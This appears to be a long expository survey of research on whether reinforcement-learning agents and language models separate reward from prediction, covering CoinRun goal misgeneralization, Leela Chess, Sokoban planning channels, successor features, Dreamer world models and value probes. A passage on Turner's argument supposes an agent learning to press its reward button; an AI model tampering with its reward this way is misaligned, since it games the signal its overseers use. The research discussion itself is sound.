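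The images from the end of the level are the strongest evidence. A value estimate depends on what the actor will do, so if the actor ignores coins, a correct critic should assign little value to a coin halfway along the level. But at the end, the actor is about to run into the coin if there is one. The correct estimate there is close to the full reward with the coin and close to zero without it, but the critic gave about the same estimate in both cases.

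The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, that the actor had learned to move right, and that neither had learned to go for the coin.

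They attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the actor and critic tend towards different solutions among those that fit the training data. The two tasks suggest a more specific explanation, similar to the one for the assembly line. In the corridor of rooms A, B and C, the correct values rise from 0.81 to 1, but the best action is "forward" in every room. In CoinRun, an actor can likewise succeed by moving right past the hazards, without information about the coin or the wall. The critic needs something that changes along the level, such as a wall that comes into view near the end.

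Training never corrected the mismatch because the agent never got past the wall. Suppose it had, and the critic's estimate was 9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it. With γ = 0.999, the TD error for walking through would be

δ = 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9 ≈ −3

and PPO would make that action less likely. After enough unrewarded visits, the critic would also lower its estimate for the wall. So the actor and critic disagreed about situations that neither had trained on, and we can't infer that they were pulling in different directions during training.

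The same reasoning supports a warning from Langosco and colleagues that an actor could learn the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function. If the coin is always on the right, moving right earns the full reward, so even a perfect critic would not train the actor to do anything else. More varied levels do reward going to the coin over simply moving right, and when the researchers moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to it.

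Another of their experiments suggests how a correct prediction can turn into a goal. In a maze game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but only because it led to a chest. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the actor still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

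The passable-wall result comes from one game, and the later studies of chess and Sokoban networks described below don't repeat the test. The most similar study compares a policy with a value head in chess and finds that they agree fairly well on average.

### Forgotten solutions in a chess network

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. A shared encoder feeds two heads. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

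The engine generates training games by playing against itself. Before each move, it runs a search that explores the moves the policy head favours and uses the value head to evaluate the resulting positions. The policy head then learns to match how often the search visited each move, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game.

Sandmann and colleagues mostly examined the network without search. They zeroed the contributions of all layers after a given one and ran the policy head on what was left, to see which move ranked first at that layer. In a "forgotten" puzzle, the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Among puzzles that were difficult for a weaker network, 8,648 were forgotten and 23,601 were solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead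 of the solution.

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value head assigns a higher win probability to the position after the solution move than to the position after the policy's move. Its average win probability after the solution move is 75.6 per cent. The two heads evaluate different positions, so this result does not show that they conflict. The policy head has to select the sacrifice, while the value head evaluates a position in which the sacrifice has already been played and the rest of the win is usually clear.

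The selection of puzzles also makes a high figure more likely. Sandmann and colleagues kept a forgotten puzzle only if the policy gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent, after the earlier correct moves had been played. The selected puzzles are therefore ones that the network handles well after the first move.

At the starting position itself, the value head's average win probability is only 21.6 per cent for forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved ones. To explain the low figure, Sandmann and colleagues used the Bellman equation. Chess gives no reward before the end of the game and they applied no discount, so the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the probability π(m|s) of each move m:

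V(s) = Σ π(m|s) V(position after m)

They calculated the right-hand side from the network's move probabilities and its estimates one move later, then compared the result with the direct estimate. The table gives the averages as percentages.

| Result | Forgotten, direct | Forgotten, from next positions | Solved, direct | Solved, from next positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 21.6 | 23.0 | 63.0 | 70.4 |
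| Draw | 42.1 | 36.0 | 21.6 | 13.6 |
| Loss | 36.3 | 41.1 | 15.4 | 16.0 |

The two calculations roughly match, although the direct estimate overstates the chance of a draw. In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the solution an average probability of 16.9 per cent. Winning chances after that move contribute 12.8 percentage points, more than half of the 23.0 total. On this account, the value head rates the starting position low because the policy probably won't play the winning move.

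However, averages can hide large errors in individual puzzles. In one forced checkmate, the policy gives a probability of 36.0 per cent to the winning queen sacrifice and 36.1 per cent to a pawn move. The value head gives a 99.3 per cent chance of winning after the sacrifice, so that move alone should add about 36 percentage points to the policy-weighted average for the starting position. But the value head's direct estimate for that position is 8.3 per cent.

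The value head also may not be predicting the policy's mistakes, because it learned from games that the engine played with search, and search usually solves these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the solution. If the engine played the solution that often and won 75.6 per cent of the time afterwards, the starting positions would have a win probability of at least 70 per cent. So the low estimates fit the policy's choices but are probably wrong for the player that generated the training games. Both heads use the same encoder, and its final activations may not represent the win clearly enough for either head to use.

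### Predictions that the policy uses

The forgotten puzzles were surprising partly because researchers had already found predictions of future moves in this network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could test whether its choice of move depends on squares that matter only for later moves.

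For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that ruined the solution but barely affected the weaker network, then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square at a time. The important square was the one where the player's second move would land (the third move, counting the opponent's reply). Patching this square in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of only 0.55.

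Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information reaches the first move. In one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, a single number controls how much the first move's square receives from the third move's square. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A simple probe also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

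*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the fifth and seventh moves, although probes were much less accurate for the seventh. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, as we would expect if it represented both. However, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in some other kinds of position.

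In the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat weaker. The network represents the winning continuation, and this raises the probability of the correct move, but the last layers still favour another move. They suspected a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they added a vector to a late layer's activations that made the policy give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. So even a prediction that has been shown to affect the policy may not determine which move it chooses.

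The Sokoban experiments controlled behaviour more directly. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's walking route with the same method that had changed the route of a box. When they intervened on the last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they used random directions. They also made the agent stand still for five steps before it started a level. The board did not change, but probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as the steps passed, which suggests that the network was still working on its plan.

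Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed how a similar network builds such plans. Many of its channels, which hold one number per square, each represent a direction of movement. A "right" channel is strongly active on a square if a box or the agent will later move right from there. When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 non-path channels.

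The connections between these channels contain part of a world model. A "right" channel passes activity one square to the right, where a push in that direction would move a box. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Walls and other obstacles add negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes that path. Training rewarded the agent for solving levels and never required it to predict the next state, yet some of the dynamics can be read directly from its weights.

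In both games, the policy and value estimate come from the same final layers. These experiments show that the policy's choices depend on predictions, but the value head may use those predictions too.

### Does the trained agent represent reward at all?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect agents trained with methods such as PPO to care mainly about reward. During training, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and this gradually shapes the network. It doesn't follow that the network represents reward or chooses actions in order to get it.

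Turner proposes defining a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. An agent that puts rubbish in a bin could earn a lot of reward in training without meeting this definition. If a person rewards it by pressing a button, the agent may later work out what the button does. But training has strengthened its habits of finding and binning rubbish, and it has never had the chance to learn to press the button.

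One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but Turner argues that they require more exploration than real agents could do. He allows that agents may care about reward to a lesser extent. He also leaves open how the argument applies to language models, which learn about the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning starts. Training could then strengthen computations that already involve that concept.

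Another objection concerns agents whose actor and critic share a network. Training the critic directly on rewards changes the shared layers, so information about reward reaches the features that the actor uses. On this view, it matters little that the policy never receives the reward as an input.

This objection is right about what information the network contains, but Turner's claim is about what the agent would choose. A shared layer may contain a good estimate of future reward that only the value head uses. Sharing may not even be necessary for the actor to have this information, since a separate actor in the Procgen experiments described earlier captured about as much of the available information about value as a shared network did. Researchers could test whether a shared actor relies on the estimate by removing the direction that the value head uses and seeing whether the actor's choices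 change. But a change might only mean that both heads use the same feature, such as the wall in CoinRun.

The Sokoban network offers some evidence for Turner's view. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so it should prefer short routes, and it generally does. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of this penalty in the path channels, where activity doesn't decrease for longer paths. Paths grow by a few squares at a time, and the network usually selects the first one to connect a box to a target, which tends to be the shortest. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The penalty seems to have shaped how the agent plans without becoming a quantity the agent uses when planning.

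The same network's value head does have to account for the step penalty, because it estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the prediction comes from the plan and the penalty per step from the value head's weights, so the two would be at least partly separate. This is still a guess, but one could test it by steering a box onto a route that takes five more steps and checking whether the value estimate falls by about 0.5.

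### Using a critic to predict behaviour

How much we can learn about an agent's behaviour from its critic's estimates depends first on whether the agent uses them to act. Leela's full engine does, and given enough search, it solves forgotten puzzles that the policy alone gets wrong, because the value head gives high estimates to the positions after the solution. Changing those estimates could therefore change the engine's moves directly.

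A separate PPO critic doesn't affect how the trained agent acts, but it can still help predict how well the agent will do in familiar situations, since it was trained to estimate this. A low estimate might mean that little reward is available or that the actor tends to miss it, and the estimate alone isn't enough to tell which.

In unfamiliar situations, a critic is better at showing that training may have gone wrong than at predicting what the agent will do. In CoinRun, the critic placed no value on the coin, which correctly suggested that training hadn't taught the agent to seek coins. But its values also implied that the agent would stop at the wall, and this was wrong all 114 times. Researchers who find an odd preference in a critic therefore need to test the actor in a level where that preference and the intended goal lead to different places.

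## Can an agent be built to keep reward and prediction apart?

Designers can build an agent with separate parts for reward and prediction and train each on its own target, although ordinary critic training doesn't require a network to keep the two apart.

### Successor features

The successor representation needs one number for every state, which is impractical in a world with a great many states. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the states with a short list of features, φ, that describes what happens at each step, such as which objects the agent picks up. They write the reward as a weighted sum of these features:

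r = φ · w

The weights w specify how much each feature is worth. Because the same weights apply at every step, they can come outside the sum of future rewards:

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent can learn them with TD updates, using the features φ in place of the reward. It learns the weights w separately, by using the features to predict the rewards it receives.

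Suppose an agent starts in a room with two doors. The left door leads to a room with an apple. The right door leads to an empty room, and then to a room with a bottle of water. The agent picks up whatever a room contains as it leaves, and the episode ends once it has picked something up. With γ = 0.9 and the features (apples, water), the values are:

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| ψ | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
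| Q when w = (0.4, 1) | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Q when w = (1, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.324 |

If apples become more valuable than water, the agent only has to replace w. Both Q-values change at once, and the agent switches to the left door without any new experience of either route.

### What successor features can't separate

Barreto and colleagues point out that the equation r = φ · w can fit any reward, because one of the features could be the reward itself. But ψ would then be the ordinary Q-function, with a weight of 1, and the equation would not separate reward from prediction. How much successor features separate the two therefore depends on the choice of φ.

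Once the designer has fixed the features, some rewards cannot be expressed. Passing through the empty room produces neither apples nor water, so its features are (0, 0), and no choice of w can reward the agent for going there. Adding a feature for every state would solve this, but it would bring back the long list that successor features were meant to avoid.

Like the successor representation, successor features depend on the old policy. Suppose the empty room has a second exit, which leads to a room with two apples. When w is (0.4, 1), two apples are worth 0.8 and the water is worth 1, so the agent learns to go for the water and ψ doesn't change. When w changes to (1, 0.4), the right door's Q-value becomes 0.324, which is correct for an agent that keeps going for the water, but an agent that went for the two apples would get 1.62. The right door is now the better choice, but the updated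 Q-values are higher for the left door.

This also means that ψ contains some information about the old reward. Someone who knows the layout of the rooms can tell from (0, 0.81) that the agent preferred one bottle of water to two apples.

Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies. Given a new w, the agent calculates each stored policy's Q-values and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If one stored policy had learned to fetch the two apples, its ψ for the right door would be (1.62, 0), and the agent would choose correctly. With exact estimates, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one. If each stored policy was optimal for its own weights, the new policy's Q-values fall short of the best possible by at most

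2 φ_max ‖w − w_j‖ / (1 − γ)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and w_j is the closest set of weights for which the agent has stored a policy. If the agent has stored only the policy that goes for the water, this limit is about 34, although no return in the example exceeds 1.62. The guarantee is therefore only informative when the new reward is very similar to an old one.

In practice, the method can do much better than this limit suggests. In one experiment, an agent collected three classes of object on its way to a goal, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Some agents learned φ from the first 20 tasks and reached good performance sooner than agents that were given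 accurate features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which made the training signal more frequent. However, such features are probably harder to interpret than a count of objects.

Agents trained to move a simulated arm to four target positions also got better at reaching eight others. But the researchers had supplied a feature for the distance to each of the 12 targets, so φ could already express the new rewards.

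### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues leave the Q-function as it is and record the agent's expectations alongside it. Their belief map, H(s,a), estimates the discounted number of future visits to every combination of state and action. Each Q-learning update has a matching update to the map:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a\*) − Q(s,a) ]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a\*) − H(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and 1(s,a) is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

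If Q and H both start at zero, then multiplying the visits in H(s,a) by their rewards and summing the results always gives Q(s,a). The proof is by induction. Both sides are zero at the start. If they match before an update, then multiplying the second rule by the rewards and summing turns 1(s,a) into r and each H into the corresponding Q. This gives the first rule, so the two sides still match after the update. The proof assumes the reward is a fixed function of the state and action.

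In the corridor of rooms A, B and C, the second walk raised B's value to 0.225. B's entry in the belief map would then contain 0.75 visits to B and 0.225 visits to C, while the correct numbers are 1 and 0.9. The map matches the current estimate, which is still wrong.

This can help explain an agent's mistakes. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it learned to stop too early in a hand. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21 if it took another card. Simulating the game from that point would show the real chance instead of the agent's learned estimate.

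The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. Q and H start with random weights, so they don't match at first, and later updates can affect the two networks differently. Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative, but a deep belief map is a second network's prediction and may differ from what the Q-network has learned. The maps can also be large. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the Q-network has 2 outputs and the belief network has 648.

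The agent doesn't use its belief map to choose actions, so editing the map wouldn't change its behaviour.

### Splitting the reward into components

Many reward functions are sums of components. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft is rewarded for landing, penalized for crashing and using its engines, and given smaller rewards for things like staying upright. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) train a critic with a separate output for each component. A weighted sum of these outputs gives the usual Q-value. They call the method SAC-D because it extends soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains an actor to choose actions with high Q-values while keeping its choices somewhat random.

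SAC-D splits the reward into parts, but each output is still a value function, so it combines reward with dynamics. Suppose the crash output is −20. The discounted chance of crashing is 20 per cent if the penalty for a crash is 100 points, and 50 per cent if it is 40 points. Someone would need to know the penalty to work out the chance from the output. If the components were instead events, such as "crashed", and the weights contained the penalties, the outputs would be successor features.

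The method also measures how much each component influences the agent's actions. It calculates how the total Q-value would change if the action changed slightly, then repeats the calculation without component i. The influence is the size of the difference:

Iᵢ = λ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

where λ is a step size and Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i. Because the components add up, this difference is just the slope of component i's own weighted Q-value. A component can therefore predict a large reward but have little influence, if the agent will get nearly the same reward whatever it does.

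MacGlashan and colleagues used this measure on a simulated two-legged robot that had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had the most influence, and the robot often didn't move at all. When the researchers gradually raised the weight of this penalty from 0.01 to 1, the robot made more progress early on.

The separate outputs can also reveal gaps in what a critic can predict. In Lunar Lander, the landing output stayed flat after touchdown, even though the reward was getting closer. The simulator waits many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. Adding the time since the spacecraft stopped moving to the observations made the predictions more accurate.

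Predicting several values is harder than predicting one, and the simplest version of SAC-D did significantly worse than SAC across eight environments. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately made the total too low, so SAC-D takes every component from whichever critic has the lower total. It also uses a training method that handles conflicts between the outputs' updates to shared layers. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC on average, although its scores varied more.

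Like successor features, the component values apply only to the current policy. Reweighting them gives that policy's value under a new reward, but doesn't show what the agent would do after retraining.

### Separate networks for dynamics and reward

Another approach is to put dynamics and reward in different networks. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) first trained a dynamics module on data from random actions, without rewards. An encoder turned each observation into an internal state, and a forward model predicted the next internal state. An inverse model inferred which action had led from one state to the next, and a decoder reconstructed the observations. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a reward module on top of it.

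The reward module consisted of an actor and a critic, so it contained an ordinary value function. This design keeps reward out of the encoder, but the reward module still contains predictions about the future. When the researchers reversed the reward so that simulated robots had to move backwards, they kept the encoder but had to retrain the reward module.

The modular agent coped well with this change. Controlling a four-legged robot called Ant, it scored −908, where lower is better, while an ordinary actor-critic agent that had first learned to move forwards scored −11.8. But the ordinary agent was a weak baseline, since it scored only 24 on the original task, compared with 508 for the modular agent.

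Training both modules at the same time was less effective. Ant scored only 54 on the original task, and two of the other three robots also did worse. Removing the inverse model from the pretrained version reduced Ant's score from 508 to 80.5, and removing the forward model reduced it to 281. These ablations show that both models help the agent learn, but they don't show that the modules divide information as intended.

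The Dreamer agents come closer to separating reward from prediction, because they include a network that predicts only immediate reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses past observations and actions into an internal state. Separate networks use this state to predict what comes next, predict the current reward and reconstruct the observation. An actor and a critic then learn mainly from sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates.

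The reward network trains directly on rewards, so it avoids the ambiguity of inferring them from values. People could also edit reward and dynamics independently, in the limited sense that changing this network's weights wouldn't affect the dynamics predictions, which don't use its output.

But such a change wouldn't immediately affect what the agent does. DreamerV3 takes its actions directly from the actor, without planning ahead, so the actor and critic would first have to retrain on imagined experience with the new reward. The critic also still combines reward and prediction.

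### Does the division hold inside the network?

Dreamer's networks all use the same internal state, and learning to predict reward normally shapes that state. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, tested how much this matters by training agents on 55 Atari games while preventing either reward prediction or image reconstruction from shaping the state. Scores are fractions of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game and then averaged.

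| What shapes the internal state | Score | Games better than full version | Games worse | Games tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| No reward prediction | 0.24 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| No image reconstruction | 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

Hafner and colleagues found the same pattern for DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, so an agent can learn to play well even if reward prediction never shapes its internal state. But this doesn't show that the normal version keeps reward and dynamics apart. Reward can also affect the internal state indirectly, because the actor that collects the data has trained on reward.

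*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes Dreamer's internal states as unstructured because each number in them may mix relevant and irrelevant information. Its method freezes the world model, then learns which numbers are needed to predict reward and make decisions. The dynamics predictions may also depend on the selected numbers. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the image decoder but still uses one internal state to predict both dynamics and reward.

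Probes confirm that this state can contain much more than the task requires. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) trained linear probes on Dreamer's internal states in four tasks. The probes explained 46 to 79 per cent of the variation in task-relevant features, such as object positions, and 1 to 81 per cent of the variation in irrelevant distractors. In one task, the distractors were easier to decode than the relevant information.

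Even when information is decodable, an agent may not be able to use it well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a different world model on a pushing task. Linear probes could decode states and actions about equally well from all four, with scores differing by at most roughly 0.03, but planning success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

These probes and ablations don't establish that reward and dynamics are separate within the shared state. A more direct test would be to remove the direction in the internal state that the reward network relies on and check whether the predictions of future states change.

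### What separation costs

Keeping reward out of the world model's training had little effect on DreamerV2's average score, but reward still affected which data the agent collected. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, removed this influence too. Their agents explored in response to internal signals, such as how surprising an observation was. The task reward trained a separate reward network, actor and critic, but couldn't change the world model or how the agents explored.

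On 25 simulated control tasks in which agents received readings from their joints, many of the exploration methods matched an agent trained on the task in the usual way. In Craftax, the fast version of Crafter, the agents saw only images, and the best reached 51 per cent of the usual agent's score. This gap combines the effects of not using the task reward to shape the world model directly and not using it to guide data collection.

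A separate world model can save effort when the task changes. Keller and colleagues let agents explore one environment with a simulated walking robot, then trained new actors inside the resulting world model to stand, walk or run. Some of these actors performed about as well as agents trained in the usual way.

In Craftax, the researchers then let the task reward update the world model during a further 500,000 steps. The best agent scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch and had the same number of steps with the task reward scored 5.9. But the best agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it had much more experience.

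Training for longer inside the frozen Craftax model eventually stopped improving the actor's initial score and made it worse at adapting later. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may represent familiar states accurately but represent the states needed for further progress poorly. If so, replacing the reward could fail even when the dynamics are stored separately, because the new reward may lead the agent into states that the model predicts badly.

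A world model that ignores reward may also leave out small but important details. DreamerV2 did unusually badly at Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. The researchers suspect that the model did not learn to represent the ball because one pixel has little effect on image reconstruction. Reconstruction can also waste capacity on irrelevant details. According to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), a variant called DreamerPro outperformed Dreamer more than fivefold when real-world scenes replaced the background. DreamerPro groups similar observations together instead of reconstructing them, so its result is stronger evidence against reconstructing every pixel than against keeping reward out of the world model.

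Letting reward shape the internal state has the opposite risk. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns that such states may lose information that a new task needs. In the aircraft-engine experiment, the encoder trained on reward lost information about wear in this way.

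## What do value estimates in language models track?

A language model usually has neither a reward network nor a value head, unlike a Dreamer agent, which is designed with a network that predicts reward. Researchers have looked for value estimates in the language model's activations, which they read with probes, and in the critics that PPO trains alongside the model.

Most of this work uses problems with checkable answers, usually in mathematics. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with almost no discounting, so the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Because the state is only the text so far, researchers can measure this probability by having the model finish the same half-written answer many times and calculating the fraction that are correct.

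### Forecasting success from activations

Xu and colleagues used TD errors to train value probes on a language model. Each probe is a two-layer network that estimates value from one layer's activations at a single token. Training reduces the squared difference between each estimate and the next, and between the last estimate and the reward.

The main test uses activations from the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Xu and colleagues measure the estimate's accuracy with AUC, the probability that the estimate is higher for a random question the model will get right than for a random one it will get wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

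They then ranked the layer's coordinates, the individual numbers in its activation vector, by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe. They removed the lowest-ranked coordinates and found that keeping fewer than 1 per cent was enough to leave AUC about the same. They call the coordinates they kept value neurons. The discarded coordinates may still contain the same information, since a probe can work without using every copy. Training a new probe on them would show how concentrated the information is.

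The probe's forecasts were modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both sets. Xu and colleagues also reported each result at the best pruning level, which favours the probe. These readings come from layers 2 to 4, where the model has done little processing of the problem, so the probe may rely on simple signs of difficulty. On another set of problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 once the model had finished its answer.

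A second kind of probe predicts TD errors. Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs, estimated the value at each boundary by sampling endings, and trained the probe to use each paragraph's average activations to predict the change in value across it. The probe again needed only a few coordinates, which they call dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. No reward arrives until the answer ends, so before then the TD errors are only changes in predicted reward.

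The correlation between predicted and measured changes was weak. It averaged 0.28 across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, counting only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. With a cut-off of 10 points, it was 0.15. Even so, the probe was useful. When three models wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted TD error, they solved 72.3 per cent of problems on average, compared with 66.1 per cent when they kept one at random. (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had earlier looked for TD learning in Llama 3 70B as it worked on tasks in its prompt.)

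### Removing the value neurons

The ablation mentioned earlier roughly halved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics by zeroing the top 1 per cent of coordinates in layer 2. Xu and colleagues did the same in three other layers, one at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Engineers normally use Wanda, the most damaging of the comparison methods, to identify the most important parts of a network when shrinking it.

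| Layer | Value neurons | Random coordinates | Wanda's top coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −38.2 | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −61.6 | −1.8 | −27.0 |
| 4 | −45.8 | −1.4 | −8.2 |
| 5 | −74.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Average | −54.9 | −0.6 | −9.4 |

Accuracy also fell by 40.2 points on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, and by 16.0 points on ARC, a science test. On two tests of factual recall, it rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. Xu and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the value neurons may be specific to reward. But they made the comparison only in layer 2, where the ablation reduced accuracy on mathematics the least. In layer 5, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 1.2 per cent, and a model that badly damaged might fail at recall too.

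The tests also differ in how much the model has to write. If the damage had a 0.2 per cent chance of ruining an answer at each token, about 55 per cent of 400-token solutions would fail, but only 1 per cent of five-token factual answers would. A task with long answers and no reasoning, such as copying out a passage, would be a better comparison.

One control casts doubt on the selection method. Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict the next token and removed the 1 per cent of coordinates it weighted most heavily. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by an average of 1.2 points. They conclude that the value neurons are different. But a language model writes by predicting the next token, so removing these coordinates should have lowered accuracy if large probe weights identified the coordinates that the model needs for a task.

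Xu and colleagues tested the concern about unusually large activations. In layer 2, they disabled four other kinds of coordinates or weights that earlier research had found to have outsized effects, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by at most 9.4 points. They still don't rule out the concern, and they don't know whether probes trained on different answers would select the same coordinates. They describe the ablations as preliminary, but in their conclusion they say the experiments confirm a specific link to reward.

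Even a perfectly controlled ablation couldn't rule out that a few coordinates represent how hard the problem is, or the quantities needed to solve it. A probe could use such coordinates to forecast success, and removing them would severely impair the model's mathematical performance, even if nothing in the model represented reward. Removing a pure forecast needn't affect performance at all, just as engineers can delete a PPO critic after training without harming the actor. The large drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model uses these coordinates for something besides forecasting. A more informative experiment would raise or lower the forecast and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to give up on a problem, while its ability to solve problems stays the same.

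### A forecast isn't a preference

The researchers' labels, not the language model, determine what the probe treats as rewarding. If we reversed the labels, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0, the probe could fit them equally well by outputting 1 minus its old estimate. This would only require changing its last layer. The weights from the activations would stay the same, so pruning would select the same value neurons. We could then cite the same neurons as evidence that the model values wrong answers.

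The same procedure could find coordinates for outcomes that nobody rewards. If the activations help predict whether an answer will be longer than 500 words, a probe trained on that outcome will rely on some coordinates more than others.

The value neurons don't seem to depend on reinforcement learning either. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions that other researchers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. About 44 per cent of the top 1 per cent of coordinates in the base model were also in the top 1 per cent in each trained version, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that much of the information was there before the model received any reward for solving these problems. Representing difficulty can help a model predict text, since people write differently about easy and hard problems.

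These probes show that a forecast of success can be decoded from the model. The researchers supply the reward part of that forecast, so evidence about the model's preferences has to come from elsewhere, such as its choices.

### When good reasoning just means a finished answer

Features that separate good answers from bad ones may also have a simpler explanation. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) passed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning runs through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations.

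A small subset of the autoencoder's 16,384 features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This score measures how distinct two clusters are, on a scale from −1 to 1. With all the features, the score was 0.005.

The researchers then checked what the text alone could explain:

- Of the high-reward answers, 99 per cent gave a final answer in a box, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones.
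- A classifier that used only the answer's length, the presence of a box, and whether the reasoning section had an end marker reached an AUC of 0.70.
- A classifier that used only words and phrases reached 0.84, or 0.75 on answers held out from training.

An autoencoder other researchers had trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all, even with its 50 most promising features. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the score of 0.79 came from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 answers, and that the features mostly reflect whether an answer is complete.

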